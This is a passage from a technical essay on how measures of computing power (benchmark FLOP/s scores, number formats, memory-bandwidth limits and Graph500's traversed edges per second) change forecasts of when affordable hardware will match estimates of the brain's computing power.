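Two chips from one maker are weak evidence for a trend, and the 32-bit row understates what cheap hardware can do in general. Nvidia gave most of the GB300's capacity to shorter numbers because AI programs use them. The RTX 4090, a $1,600 gaming card, does about as much 32-bit arithmetic as the GB300. But a forecaster who needs 32-bit arithmetic can't assume that it gets cheaper at the rate quoted for AI chips. Speed in a format can even fall from one chip to the next. In the Epoch AI table, the speed on 8-bit whole numbers falls from 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for Nvidia's B200 to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ for Blackwell Ultra.

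Larger samples also show different rates for different kinds of arithmetic. Epoch AI cites a 2019 estimate by Asya Bergal that performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years in 32-bit arithmetic, every 3.0 years in 16-bit, and every 1.8 years in 16-bit when the chip could fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step. For speed alone, Epoch AI reports growth of 36% a year in 16-bit operations and a similar trend in 32-bit ones. It counts gains from tensor cores and new number formats on top of this growth, and credits them with about half of the overall improvement since their introduction.

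That 36% may contain a splice error. The data list separate 16-bit speeds with and without tensor cores, but for the B200 both entries are 2.2 × 10¹⁵. As a result, the series without tensor cores jumps seventeenfold between the H100 and the B200, while the tensor-core series doubles. Most of that seventeenfold jump seems to come from a change in what the entry measures.

The estimate of 49% a year since 2023, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* repeated in November 2026, counts bit-operations, so halving the length of the numbers counts as an improvement only if the chip more than doubles its speed. Epoch's earlier estimate, in Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, was much lower. It covered a different period and included each chip's share of the cost of the server around it, whereas the newer estimate includes only the price of the chip or its card.

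The choice of price matters for ordinary computers too. Nordhaus cites a Dell computer that cost $809 in 2005 and contained a $218 processor. Dividing its speed by the price of the processor instead of the whole computer makes computing look 3.7 times cheaper, a difference equal to more than two years of growth at a rate of tenfold every four years.

### Do splice errors wash out?

An eightfold error at one splice has little effect on the slope of the long curve. At Nordhaus's average rate, computing per dollar improved by about 12 orders of magnitude between 1945 and 2006, or tenfold every 5.1 years. The error would change that figure to somewhere between 4.8 and 5.5 years.

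But a forecast also needs today's level, P, and a longer history doesn't reduce an error in P. The eightfold difference between the A100 and L40 conversions moves the crossing date by 3.6 years whether the series covers ten years or a hundred. Over short periods, a splice error also distorts the slope. If real growth were 21% a year for a decade, one eightfold splice error would make it look like 49% a year.

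The reply also works best if the errors are random, with some pushing the curve up and others down. But recent number formats have mostly shrunk, from 32 bits to 16, then 8 and 4, and a chart that always uses the fastest advertised speed counts each reduction as growth. This source of growth is limited because a 4-bit format can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit.

Claims that growth is speeding up are especially sensitive to how speed is measured, because they depend on the last few points. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price* includes a table that mixes 8-bit and 16-bit speeds on one scale of FLOP/s per $1,000. The H100 appears twice, and its 8-bit figure is double its 16-bit figure. The RTX 4090's entry is labeled 8-bit but matches the card's 32-bit speed in the Epoch AI data, which lists a speed eight times higher for 8-bit whole numbers. Using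 the higher speed would move the card from last place in the table to first.

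## Why does one computer have many FLOP/s scores?

El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has three benchmark scores in 2026, all in floating-point operations per second. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists 1.809 exaflop/s on HPL (High Performance Linpack, the benchmark behind the TOP500 ranking), 0.0174 exaflop/s on HPCG and 16.7 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP. The highest score is about 960 times the lowest. If computing power per dollar grows tenfold every four years, switching between those two scores would move a forecast's crossing date by almost twelve years, even though the unit is the same.

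One computer has many FLOP/s scores because benchmarks differ in how many bits each number has and in how much data the computer has to move for each operation.

### Number formats and peak speeds

A floating-point format uses one bit for the sign of a number, some bits for an exponent that sets its size, and the rest for a fraction that holds its digits. Fewer fraction bits mean coarser rounding, as the number one third shows:

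| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Stored value of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | 0.3333333333333333 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.33333334 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.33325 |
| FP8 (a common version) | 4 | 3 | 0.34375 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

FP4 has only 15 different values, from −6 to 6. AI software makes it usable by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale factor, so one block can hold tiny values and another large ones.

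Computers calculate faster with shorter numbers for two reasons. A multiplying circuit has to combine every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so halving the number of digits shrinks the circuit to roughly a quarter of its size, and designers can fit more circuits on the chip. Shorter numbers also take up less space, so memory can deliver more of them in the same time. AMD's *Low precision floating point types* describes FP8 as a format for deep learning inference, which means running a trained AI model.

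Low-precision arithmetic can lose small contributions. In FP16, a 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048 because the format can't represent 2,049. A program that added thousands of weak inputs to a model neuron could lose many of them this way. AI chips reduce the problem by multiplying 16-bit numbers and keeping the running total in 32 bits. According to the HPL-MxP benchmark project, most physics and chemistry simulations still need 64-bit accuracy, while machine learning works with 32 bits or fewer.

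Chip makers also advertise "sparse" peak speeds. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, which halves the time they take. The maker counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, so the advertised peak doubles. A network wired like a brain has far more zeros than that, since each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. But this hardware can skip at most half the multiplications, so even the doubled figure is a poor guide to how fast such a network would run.

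The peak speeds planned for FugakuNEXT, a Japanese supercomputer due around 2030, vary widely. *The Convergence of HPC AI and Quantum* (Matsuoka, 2025) gives minimum targets for the machine's GPUs of 3 exaflop/s in FP64, 150 in FP16, 300 in FP8, and 600 in FP8 with sparsity. The last target is 200 times the first, a difference equal to about nine years of growth in the same forecast.

Publicity for a new machine may mention only one of these speeds. When another Japanese machine, ABCI 3.0, was announced with "more than 6 exaflops of AI oomph", The Next Platform's *AIST taps HPE and Nvidia for next gen AI cloud machine* (2024) noted that readers might suspect a sparse figure, since "vendors always quote the largest numbers they can". The manufacturer specified only that the speed was in FP16. *ABCI 3.0*, a summary by AIST, the institute that runs the machine, lists 6.22 exaflop/s in FP16 and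 0.415 in FP64, a fifteenfold difference.

### What the benchmarks compute

HPL solves a dense system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. It rewrites the table of coefficients as the product of two triangular tables, a method called LU factorization. In a triangular system, one equation contains a single unknown, the next contains that unknown and one more, and so on, so the machine can solve them in turn. Nearly all the computation is in the factorization, and most of that is multiplying large blocks of numbers.

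SoftBank operates CHIE-4, an AI machine in Japan with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs (SoftBank, 2025). TOP500 lists 9,795,584 equations for its run, which means about 9.6 × 10¹³ coefficients and 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations. At CHIE-4's score of 135.4 petaflop/s (1.354 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s), that takes about 77 minutes. Arithmetic speed is the main limit because the machine does about 6.5 million operations per coefficient, so it can reuse each block of numbers many times before fetching another.

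HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradient) solves a sparse system of equations, in which each equation involves only a few of the unknowns. It imitates a physical simulation on a three-dimensional grid. Each point interacts with its 26 nearest neighbours, so an equation has at most 27 coefficients however large the grid is. The program starts from a guess and repeatedly improves it. In each pass through the table of coefficients, it fetches each one from memory and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. The table is much too large for the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units, so the next pass has to fetch everything again. The processors also have to exchange results with their neighbours and combine sums across the whole machine.

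Memory bandwidth is therefore the main limit on HPCG, and most of the arithmetic units sit idle. On the November 2025 HPCG list, El Capitan reaches 0.6% of its peak speed, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, reaches 0.3%. The highest percentage on the list is 5.6%, from a Japanese Earth Simulator machine whose vector processors suit this kind of work.

HPL-MxP solves a dense system of linear equations, like HPL, but does most of the arithmetic in low precision. The machine first factorizes the matrix in low precision to get a rough solution. It then repeatedly calculates in 64-bit arithmetic how far the solution is from satisfying the equations and uses the low-precision factors to estimate a correction.

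The same trick works for a single division. Suppose someone needs 1/7 and has only a rough value, 0.14. Multiplying it by 7 gives 0.98, which is 0.02 short of 1. Multiplying that shortfall by the rough value gives a correction of 0.14 × 0.02 = 0.0028, so the new answer is 0.1428. Multiplying this by 7 gives a result only 0.0004 short of 1, and the next correction brings the answer to 0.142856. Each round uses the same rough value and cuts the error fiftyfold, as long as the shortfall is computed exactly.

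HPL-MxP's *Rules* require the final answer to pass the same accuracy test as HPL's, within 50 rounds of correction. They also define the score as about 2*n*³/3 operations, as in HPL, divided by the total time. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, point out that the result is not "the traditional flop/s", because the operations differ in precision from one stage to the next. El Capitan's score of 16.7 exaflop/s is the speed it would have needed to finish in the same time using HPL's standard method.

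People can dispute whether that should count as computing power. Lockwood objects in *HPL MxP* that the benchmark mostly measures how fast a machine multiplies short numbers. The correction stage takes very little of the time in large runs, so switching the factorization from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the score, even though the machine solves the same problem to the same accuracy. The benchmark's equations are also easier than HPL's because they are generated so that the machine doesn't have to keep reordering them to stop rounding errors from growing.

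HPL-MxP does produce an answer with 64-bit accuracy sooner, which is useful to someone with equations of this kind to solve. But Lockwood is right that the score doesn't apply to problems where low precision doesn't lead to a good answer. The organisers have accepted part of the objection, since Dongarra and Luszczek give 16 bits as the minimum precision. Lockwood attributes that limit to 8-bit entries that were distorting the rankings. TOP500 lists two HPL-MxP scores for ABCI 3.0, 2.368 and 1.216 exaflop/s, without explaining them. Switching between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers would produce a gap of about that size.

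### The 2026 scores

The table gives TOP500's figures for June 2026 in petaflop/s, with each machine's rank in brackets. The last column divides the HPL-MxP score by the HPCG score.

| Machine | FP64 peak | HPL | HPCG | HPL-MxP | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,736 | 2,198 (1) | 22.00 (1) | 7,923 (4) | 360 |
| El Capitan | 2,821 | 1,809 (2) | 17.41 (2) | 16,700 (1) | 960 |
| Frontier | 2,056 | 1,353 (3) | 14.05 (4) | 11,400 (3) | 810 |
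| Aurora | 1,980 | 1,012 (4) | 5.61 (6) | 11,600 (2) | 2,070 |
| Fugaku | 537 | 442 (9) | 16.00 (3) | 2,000 (10) | 125 |
| CHIE-4 | 152 | 135 (21) | 3.76 (8) | 3,300 (7) | 880 |

China's LineShine has a slightly lower 64-bit peak than El Capitan, but its HPL score is 80% of its peak, compared with 64% for El Capitan. On HPL-MxP, El Capitan is more than twice as fast. LineShine's HPL-MxP score is only 3.6 times its HPL score, which TOP500 attributes to its design, because it uses only general-purpose processors and has no dedicated circuits for low-precision arithmetic. El Capitan's HPL-MxP score is 9.2 times its HPL score, though the table in *Highlights* gives 9.6 because it uses an older HPL score.

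Aurora and Japan's Fugaku switch rank by wider margins. Aurora is 2.3 times as fast as Fugaku on HPL and 5.8 times as fast on HPL-MxP, but Fugaku is 2.9 times as fast as Aurora on HPCG. No single factor can therefore convert HPL scores to HPCG scores for both machines. Which of the two is the closer match for the brain depends on whether the brain's work is more like HPL or HPCG.

CHIE-4 has the largest gain from HPL to HPL-MxP in the table, 24.4-fold. According to the survey *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024), arithmetic limits both benchmarks, so the speed-up should approach the ratio of the machine's low-precision peak to its 64-bit peak. CHIE-4 uses Nvidia B200 GPUs, and its 64-bit peak works out to at most 3.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per GPU. Epoch AI lists the B200's 16-bit peak as 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 58 times as much. CHIE-4 therefore got less than half of the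 theoretical gain, partly because some of the calculation still uses 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

A large gain can also reflect weak 64-bit hardware. Dongarra and Luszczek note that 64-bit speed fell when Nvidia moved from its Hopper GPUs to the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. A forecaster charting FP64 speed would see a decline, while one charting the FP16 speed of AI chips would see a doubling.

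These differences also affect when a machine passes a milestone. Fugaku passed 10¹⁸ operations per second on HPL-MxP when its HPL score was a little over 0.4 × 10¹⁸. By HPL-MxP, a supercomputer had then reached a brain estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but by HPL, Fugaku was still less than halfway there. On HPCG, even LineShine would have to be 45 times faster to reach that estimate.

In November, TOP500 (2026) reported no changes in the top ten and only 27 new systems among the 500, the fewest ever. Xinhua reported that LineShine kept the lead on HPCG with the same score.

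### The roofline model

The roofline model, which the computer scientists Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009, predicts which resource will limit a program. It needs two facts about the machine, its peak speed and its memory bandwidth, and one about the program, the number of operations it does for each byte it moves to or from memory:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

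A hypothetical chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and move 4 × 10¹² bytes per second, which works out to 250 operations per byte. A program must do at least that many operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy. If it does fewer, it has to wait for data, and faster arithmetic won't speed it up.

Multiplying two dense tables of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, because each of the 10⁸ results needs 10,000 multiplications and about as many additions. The chip reads two tables and writes one. At two bytes per number, it moves 6 × 10⁸ bytes, so it does about 3,300 operations per byte. The memory could supply enough data for 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so the chip runs at its peak of 10¹⁵. This assumes that the chip fetches each number only once. Real chips fetch some numbers several times, but the margin is wide enough to allow for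 that.

Now suppose the chip runs a network wired like a brain, where each neuron connects to a scattered few thousand others. When a neuron fires, the program goes through its list of connections. For each one, it reads a two-byte weight and a four-byte address for the receiving neuron, then does one multiplication and one addition. That is two operations for six bytes, or a third of an operation per byte. The attainable speed is

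4 × 10¹² × 1/3 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s

which is 0.13% of the peak. The chip is about 750 times slower on this task than on the dense product, with the same circuits and the same number format.

Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the receiving neurons' running totals are already stored close to the processor. If each total is at an unpredictable place in main memory, and the memory delivers 64 bytes at a time, the two operations require moving 70 bytes instead of six. The speed drops to about 1.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, nearly 9,000 times lower than the peak. A program that only follows connections and does no floating-point arithmetic would score zero FLOP/s, however much work the machine did, which is why the Graph500 benchmark uses traversed edges per second instead.

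One reply is that a machine could match the brain without copying its wiring. AI models mostly use dense tables, which the chips are built to process. This is a good reason not to treat the sparse figure as the true speed of AI hardware, but dense tables don't guarantee peak speed either. When a language model writes for a single user, the chip has to read each two-byte weight from memory for every new piece of text, and it uses that weight for one multiplication and one addition. That is one operation per byte, so the imaginary chip would reach 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 0.4% of its peak.

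Serving many users together solves the problem, because the chip can read a weight once and apply it to 250 users' texts. This raises the work to 250 operations per byte, which is enough for the chip to reach its peak speed if other data traffic is small. A forecast based on peak speed is therefore more plausible for a data centre running hundreds of copies of an artificial mind than for a $1,000 machine running one. A single copy can't easily reach peak speed by working on 250 moments at once, because what it does at one moment depends on what it did just before.

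Shorter numbers speed up a program much less when bandwidth is the limit. In a sparse calculation with eight-byte coefficients and four-byte addresses, switching to four-byte coefficients cuts the traffic from 12 bytes to eight per coefficient. The program then runs at best 1.5 times as fast, even if the chip's arithmetic is 16 times faster in the shorter format.

### Arithmetic speed has outgrown bandwidth

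*AI and Memory Wall* (2024), by Amir Gholami and colleagues, found that memory had not kept pace with arithmetic. The gap between peak and attainable speed has therefore widened, so a forecaster can't correct for it just once. The paper estimated how fast three properties of server hardware had grown over the previous 20 years: peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, and the bandwidth of the interconnects that link processors.

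| Property | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years | Years for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | 3.0-fold | about 60,000-fold | 4.2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6-fold | about 110-fold | 9.8 |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.4-fold | about 30-fold | 13.7 |

At these rates, hardware that falls short of the brain by a factor of 10,000 would catch up in about 17 years if arithmetic is the limit, 39 years if memory bandwidth is, and 55 years if the interconnect is. These rates are for speed, and growth per dollar could differ, but dividing all three speeds by the same price leaves the relative gap between them unchanged.

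Part of the gap comes from the move to shorter numbers. Going from 32 bits to 16 also lets memory transfer twice as many numbers at the same bandwidth, but measuring bandwidth in bytes per second doesn't show this. So for a program that can use shorter numbers, memory has improved somewhat more than the table suggests.

Benchmark scores avoid that complication, because HPL and HPCG both use 64-bit numbers. Fugaku led the HPCG list in 2020. LineShine, which leads it in 2026, has five times Fugaku's HPL score but only 1.4 times its HPCG score. The growth factor on HPL is 3.6 times the growth factor on HPCG, and this ratio is the same for speed per dollar, whatever the two machines cost.

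But Fugaku was unusually good at HPCG for its time, so starting from it exaggerates the divergence. Lawrence Livermore's older machine Sierra, which uses Nvidia's V100 GPUs, is a more typical starting point. El Capitan has 19 times Sierra's HPL score and 9.7 times its HPCG score, so the gain on HPL was only about twice as large.

The most recent chips reverse the trend in 64-bit arithmetic. On the November 2025 HPCG list, machines with Nvidia's V100 reach 1.3% to 1.8% of their peak speed, those with the later H100 mostly reach 0.4% to 1.0%, and those with the newer B200 reach 2.5% to 2.9%. Faster memory probably accounts for some of the improvement, but so does the fall in 64-bit peak speed, since a lower peak makes the same HPCG score a larger share. CHIE-4's HPCG score is only 0.04% of its 16-bit peak of about 9 exaflop/s.

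A forecaster building a price-performance curve from HPCG scores would also have little data. The first HPCG list, published in 2014, had 15 machines (HPCG, 2025). The November 2025 list has 129, a little over a quarter of the TOP500. It doesn't include JUPITER Booster, Europe's fastest computer, whose operators hadn't submitted a score.

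## What does a score in traversed edges per second measure?

The Graph500 list began in 2010 because supercomputer users were increasingly analysing large networks on machines designed for three-dimensional physics simulations. Bader, Berry and colleagues argued in *Graph 500 Benchmarks 1 (“Search”) and 2 (“Shortest Path”)* (2010) that such machines suit this work badly, and that nobody could improve their performance without a meaningful benchmark. Their benchmark involves almost no arithmetic and measures performance in a new unit, traversed edges per second (TEPS).

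In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (vertices) and links between pairs of them (edges). The organisers at first ranked machines by the size of the graph each one searched. Graph500 (2011) announced that the November 2011 list would rank them by TEPS instead. SPEC, whose test programs Nordhaus used, now has its own version of the benchmark, *854.graph500_s*.

### The benchmark, step by step

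Whoever runs the benchmark chooses one number, the scale. A graph of scale 26 has 2²⁶ vertices, about 67 million, and 16 times as many edges, about 1.07 billion. It takes up about 17 gigabytes. Each step up in scale doubles the graph's size, so a graph of scale 42 has 70 trillion edges and takes up about 1.1 petabytes.

A generator program then places the edges at random, but unevenly. Each edge corresponds to a cell in a square table with one row and one column for every vertex, and the cell's row and column are the two ends of the edge. To choose the cell, the program divides the table into quarters, picks one with probabilities of 57%, 19%, 19% and 5%, and repeats the process within that quarter until it reaches a single cell. This gives a few vertices far more edges than the rest. At each division, the edge lands in the upper half with probability 0.76, so at scale 26 the top row gets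 0.76²⁶ of the edges, or about 860,000. The first column gets as many, so the vertex they share belongs to about 1.7 million edges, while the average vertex belongs to 32. The program then shuffles the vertex numbers and the list of edges, so that a machine can't gain speed from neighbours being stored close together in memory.

The machine next turns the list of edges into whatever data structure suits its search program. It must time this step, but the time doesn't affect the score. The benchmark then picks 64 starting vertices at random, and the machine searches from each in turn. Each search is breadth-first, which means it finds the neighbours of the starting vertex, then their neighbours, and so on until it finds no new vertices. For every vertex it reaches, the search records a "parent", the vertex it came from. An untimed check confirms that the parents form a correct search tree.

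The score for one search is

TEPS = edges in the part of the graph that the search reached ÷ time in seconds

and the machine's overall score is the harmonic mean of the 64 results. The harmonic mean gives slow searches more weight. If one search runs at 100 GTEPS (billion TEPS) and another at 300, their harmonic mean is 150, which is also the total number of edges divided by the total time if both searches cover the same edges.

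The score leaves out the time a machine takes to construct the graph, which can be long. On Graph500's June 2025 list, the American supercomputer Frontier and China's Pengcheng Cloudbrain-II have similar scores, 29,655 and 28,463 GTEPS, for graphs of the same size. Each took about 0.6 seconds per search, but Frontier built its graph in 30 seconds, while Cloudbrain-II needed almost 16 hours. Spending 16 hours on construction is reasonable for a network that a machine will search millions of times, but not for one whose links keep changing.

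### A search by hand

An example graph has eight vertices, A to H, and 13 edges. A links to B, C and D, which also link to one another. E links to B, C and D, and F links to C, D and E. The last edge joins G and H, which have no connection to the rest.

A simple program starting at A checks A's three links and finds B, C and D. It then checks all 14 links of those three vertices. Most lead to vertices it has already found, but it discovers E from B and F from C. In the third round, it checks the seven links of E and F and finds nothing new, so it stops.

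The program has now made 24 checks, one from each end of the 12 edges in A's part of the graph. If a check takes 100 nanoseconds, the search takes 2.4 microseconds and scores 12 / 0.0000024 = 5 million TEPS. The edge between G and H doesn't count because the search never reached it. The program could also have recorded D as the parent of F, since the benchmark accepts any correct tree.

### How a program can score for edges it skips

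In 2012, the computer scientists Scott Beamer, Krste Asanović and David Patterson published a faster method, direction-optimizing search. The simple program works top-down, checking all the links of each vertex it has just found for new vertices. Their method can also work bottom-up, checking the links of each vertex not yet in the tree for one found in the previous round. It can stop checking a vertex's links at the first match, because each vertex needs only one parent.

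Working bottom-up is wasteful when the last round found few vertices, because the program checks every unvisited vertex for a link to those few and finds none for nearly all of them. It is faster once the last round found a large share of the graph. In a Graph500 graph this happens quickly, because the search soon reaches the vertices with huge numbers of edges, and most others link to one of them. The program therefore starts top-down and switches to bottom-up when a round finds enough new vertices.

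In the eight-vertex graph, the program switches after the first round. For E, it checks the link to B and then stops. For F, it checks the link to C and then stops. It checks the link between G and H from both ends without success, and does so again in the third round.

| Round | Latest vertices found | Checks, top-down only | Checks, with switching | New vertices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 3 | B, C, D |
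| 2 | B, C, D | 14 | 4 | E, F |
| 3 | E, F | 7 | 2 | none |
| Total | | 24 | 9 | |

At the same 100 nanoseconds per check, the search now takes 0.9 microseconds. The score is still based on 12 edges, so it rises from 5 million to 13.3 million TEPS, although the program never checked seven of them.

The benchmark's rules allow this. Bader and colleagues accept any search method that produces a correct tree, and they count every edge in the part of the graph that the search reached. This includes duplicate edges and edges from a vertex to itself, which the generator sometimes produces and the program may ignore. A TEPS score therefore resembles an HPL-MxP score, which is calculated from the number of operations in the standard method, whatever method the machine used.

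Scoring this way makes sense for search, because someone who needs a search tree cares how soon it is ready, and a program that builds it with less work deserves a better score. But whether a program can skip edges depends on the task. A simulated neuron has to add up all the signals that arrive, so the program simulating it can't stop at the first signal. A forecaster who reads a TEPS score as the number of connections a machine can process each second will overestimate the machine, possibly by a lot.

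The top single-computer scores would be hard to explain if the machines didn't skip edges. Tianhe-HNU, a Hunan University machine with 64 processor cores, scores 1,845 GTEPS, or about 29 billion edges per core per second. A core completes only a few billion clock cycles per second, so without skipping it would have to process several edges per cycle, and the data for each would have to arrive in time.

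### How much does software change the score?

Japan's Fugaku led the Graph500 list from June 2020 to June 2025, and its score almost tripled in that time. The entries below come from the published Graph500 lists, Channel Drive's *Fujitsu RIKEN win international accolades with supercomputer Fugaku* and Frontier Enterprise. A node is one of the separate computers that make up the machine.

| Date | Nodes | Edges in the graph | GTEPS | GTEPS per node |
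|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 92,160 | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 70,980 | 0.77 |
| November 2020 | 158,976 | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 102,955 | 0.65 |
| May 2023 | 152,064 | 7.0 × 10¹³ | 137,096 | 0.90 |
| November 2023 | 152,064 | 7.0 × 10¹³ | 138,867 | 0.91 |
| June 2025 | 152,064 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 204,068 | 1.34 |

The first increase came mostly from using more of the machine. After November 2020, the score doubled on 4% fewer nodes. Better software is probably the main reason, but the graph also became four times larger. A larger graph can raise a big machine's score because the nodes must wait for one another after every round of the search, and waiting takes up a smaller share of the time when each round contains more work.

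That doubling amounts to growth of about 16% a year without any new hardware. A forecaster who fitted the growth rate, g, to Fugaku's scores would mistake this growth for progress in computers. The gain would also be a one-off, since there is a limit to how efficient a program can become.

Some older machines are easier to compare. The June 2025 list still includes seven IBM BlueGene/Q computers from 2012 that each have 2,048 nodes, with the same processors and amount of memory. Six of them score 769 GTEPS. The seventh, Cetus at Argonne National Laboratory, scores 1,384, although on a graph half the size.

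Scores for machines built with Nvidia's H100 chips differ even more. On the same list, a cluster of 512 H100 nodes in a Dallas data centre of the cloud company CoreWeave scores 126,815 GTEPS, and Nvidia's own Eos machine, with 416 nodes, scores 39,085. The Dallas cluster is 2.6 times as fast per node. It ran a custom program, whereas Eos used cuGraph, a general-purpose software library, and searched a graph a quarter of the size. If computing power per dollar grows tenfold every four years, a forecast that used the Eos score as the speed of an H100 would put the crossing date 1.7 years later than one that used the Dallas score.

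Five months later, CoreWeave's data centre in Dallas set the record on the November 2025 list. Nvidia reports 410,000 GTEPS on 8,192 H100s, more than three times the June score with twice as many chips. Its engineers had rewritten how the chips communicate. Each chip stores part of the graph, so when a search follows an edge to a vertex on another chip, it has to send a small message there. Earlier programs sent these messages through ordinary processors, which handle a few hundred streams at once. The new program lets the H100s send messages straight to the network from hundreds of thousands of parallel threads, and bundles them to use the network efficiently.

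This suggests that many other scores on the list are well below what the hardware could do. Frontier, for example, ran a program derived from Fugaku's. Fugaku has no GPUs, so that program may have left most of Frontier's hardware idle. Frontier has three times Fugaku's HPL score but only a seventh of Fugaku's TEPS score, and the design of the machine may not explain all of that difference.

### How much does the size of the graph matter?

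The benchmark lets each team choose its own scale, and the list ranks all the results together. These are some of the entries for June 2025:

| Machine | Nodes | Edges in the graph | GTEPS | GTEPS per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku | 152,064 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 204,068 | 1.3 |
| CoreWeave, Dallas | 512 | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 126,815 | 248 |
| Aurora | 8,192 | 7.0 × 10¹³ | 69,373 | 8.5 |
| Eos | 416 | 4.4 × 10¹² | 39,085 | 94 |
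| Frontier | 9,248 | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 29,655 | 3.2 |
| Tianhe-HNU | 1 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1,845 | 1,845 |

Tianhe-HNU is a single computer. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), which ranks machines by TEPS per watt, lists its power use as 83 watts. Frontier has more than 9,000 nodes but is only 16 times as fast. Tianhe-HNU also ranks above several BlueGene/Q machines with 4,096 nodes each. But Frontier's score is for a graph 16,384 times larger than Tianhe-HNU's.

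Small graphs are easier to traverse for two reasons. First, a program needs one bit per vertex to keep track of which vertices it has found. At scale 26 that comes to 8 megabytes, which can fit in the fast memory on a processor chip. At scale 40, the size of Frontier's graph, it is 137 gigabytes. Second, a small graph fits into one computer, so the program sends no messages over a network, whereas at scale 40 most edges lead to a vertex on another node.

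One pair of results on the energy list nearly isolates the effect of graph size. An IBM computer with an Nvidia P100 chip scores 204 GTEPS at scale 26. A machine with the same description scores 41.7 GTEPS at scale 30, where the graph is 16 times larger. The score probably drops because the larger graph, at more than 200 gigabytes, does not fit in the P100's memory.

Better software can make up for some of this. A 64-core prototype in Tianjin scores 884 GTEPS at scale 26 with one program and 1,055 at scale 30 with another. A larger graph also does little to reduce the score per node when the machine grows with it. A BlueGene/Q with 512 nodes scores 172 GTEPS at scale 33, and one with eight times as many nodes scores 1,427 at scale 36, slightly more than eight times the score. So the big losses seem to come when a graph no longer fits in a chip's own memory or in a single computer.

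Graph500 partly allows for size by ranking energy efficiency separately for "small data" and "big data", divided at scale 30. The best small-data result is Tianhe-HNU's 22.3 GTEPS per watt, and the best big-data result is 6.3. TSUBAME4.0, a 128-node machine in Japan, reaches only 0.014 GTEPS per watt at scale 31. Its entries also show that the power data are imprecise, since the June list gives its power use as 885 kilowatts and the energy list gives 394 kilowatts for the same speed.

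Large graphs are the relevant ones for a forecast about brains. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the brain has 10¹⁴ connections. Fugaku's latest graph has 1.4 × 10¹⁴ edges, while Tianhe-HNU's has about a hundred-thousandth of Kurzweil's number. But a forecaster who wants to know how many TEPS $1,000 buys will be tempted to use small machines, because those are the ones priced near $1,000, and small machines get their best scores on small graphs. Tianhe-HNU's score per node is 575 times Frontier's. If the two nodes cost the same, switching from one score to the other would move the crossing date by 11 years at tenfold growth every four years. Frontier's nodes contain several GPUs and almost certainly cost more, so the difference per dollar is probably even larger.

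### The record since 2014

Sequoia, a BlueGene/Q at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, held the record in 2014 with 23,751 GTEPS. Fugaku's predecessor, the K computer, later scored 31,303. Fugaku more than doubled that in June 2020, when it searched 17.6 trillion edges in about a quarter of a second. Nvidia scored 410,000 GTEPS in November 2025, and RIKEN's *Results of the World Supercomputer Rankings for “Fugaku” (November 2025)* (2025) ranked Fugaku second.

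From Sequoia to the H100 cluster, the record rose 17-fold in eleven years, or tenfold every 8.9 years. Gholami and colleagues found that peak arithmetic speed grew tenfold every 4.2 years and memory bandwidth tenfold every 9.8 years. The record therefore grew much more slowly than arithmetic speed and at close to the same rate as memory bandwidth. The similarity to bandwidth is plausible, since a search spends most of its time fetching data, but it may be partly a coincidence because the record also reflects better programs and machines of very different sizes.

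The record can't show how fast performance per dollar has grown either, because Graph500 doesn't list prices. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says its run delivered three times the performance per dollar of a comparable top-ten entry that used about 9,000 nodes. It doesn't give the prices behind that comparison.

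## How many FLOP/s would match a brain?

Nobody can run Linpack or Graph500 on a brain, so its computing power has to be estimated by calculation. The estimates that AI Impacts collected range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about how the brain works, but authors who use the same calculation can also reach very different figures.

The usual method, which Kurzweil used in 2001, counts signals at synapses and assigns some number of operations to each. Carlsmith quotes a 1996 version by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas and a 1998 version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

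| | Freitas | Bostrom | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ | 10 |
| Synapses per neuron | 10³ | 5 × 10³ | 5 |
| Signals per second at each synapse | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Operations per signal | 1/64 | 5 | 320 |
| Operations per second | 1.6 × 10¹² | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 160,000 |

Freitas counted each signal as one bit and every 64 bits as one operation, because he was comparing the brain with supercomputers that work on 64-bit numbers. Bostrom counted each signal as five bits and every bit as one operation. This is the largest disagreement in the table. Better neuroscience could settle the disagreements in the other three rows, but not this one, because it is about units.

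Estimates far above 10¹⁷ usually come from counting something smaller than a synapse. The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in a 2018 talk that a real-time molecular simulation of the brain would need about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s, which is above the top of AI Impacts' range.

### Three levels of simulation

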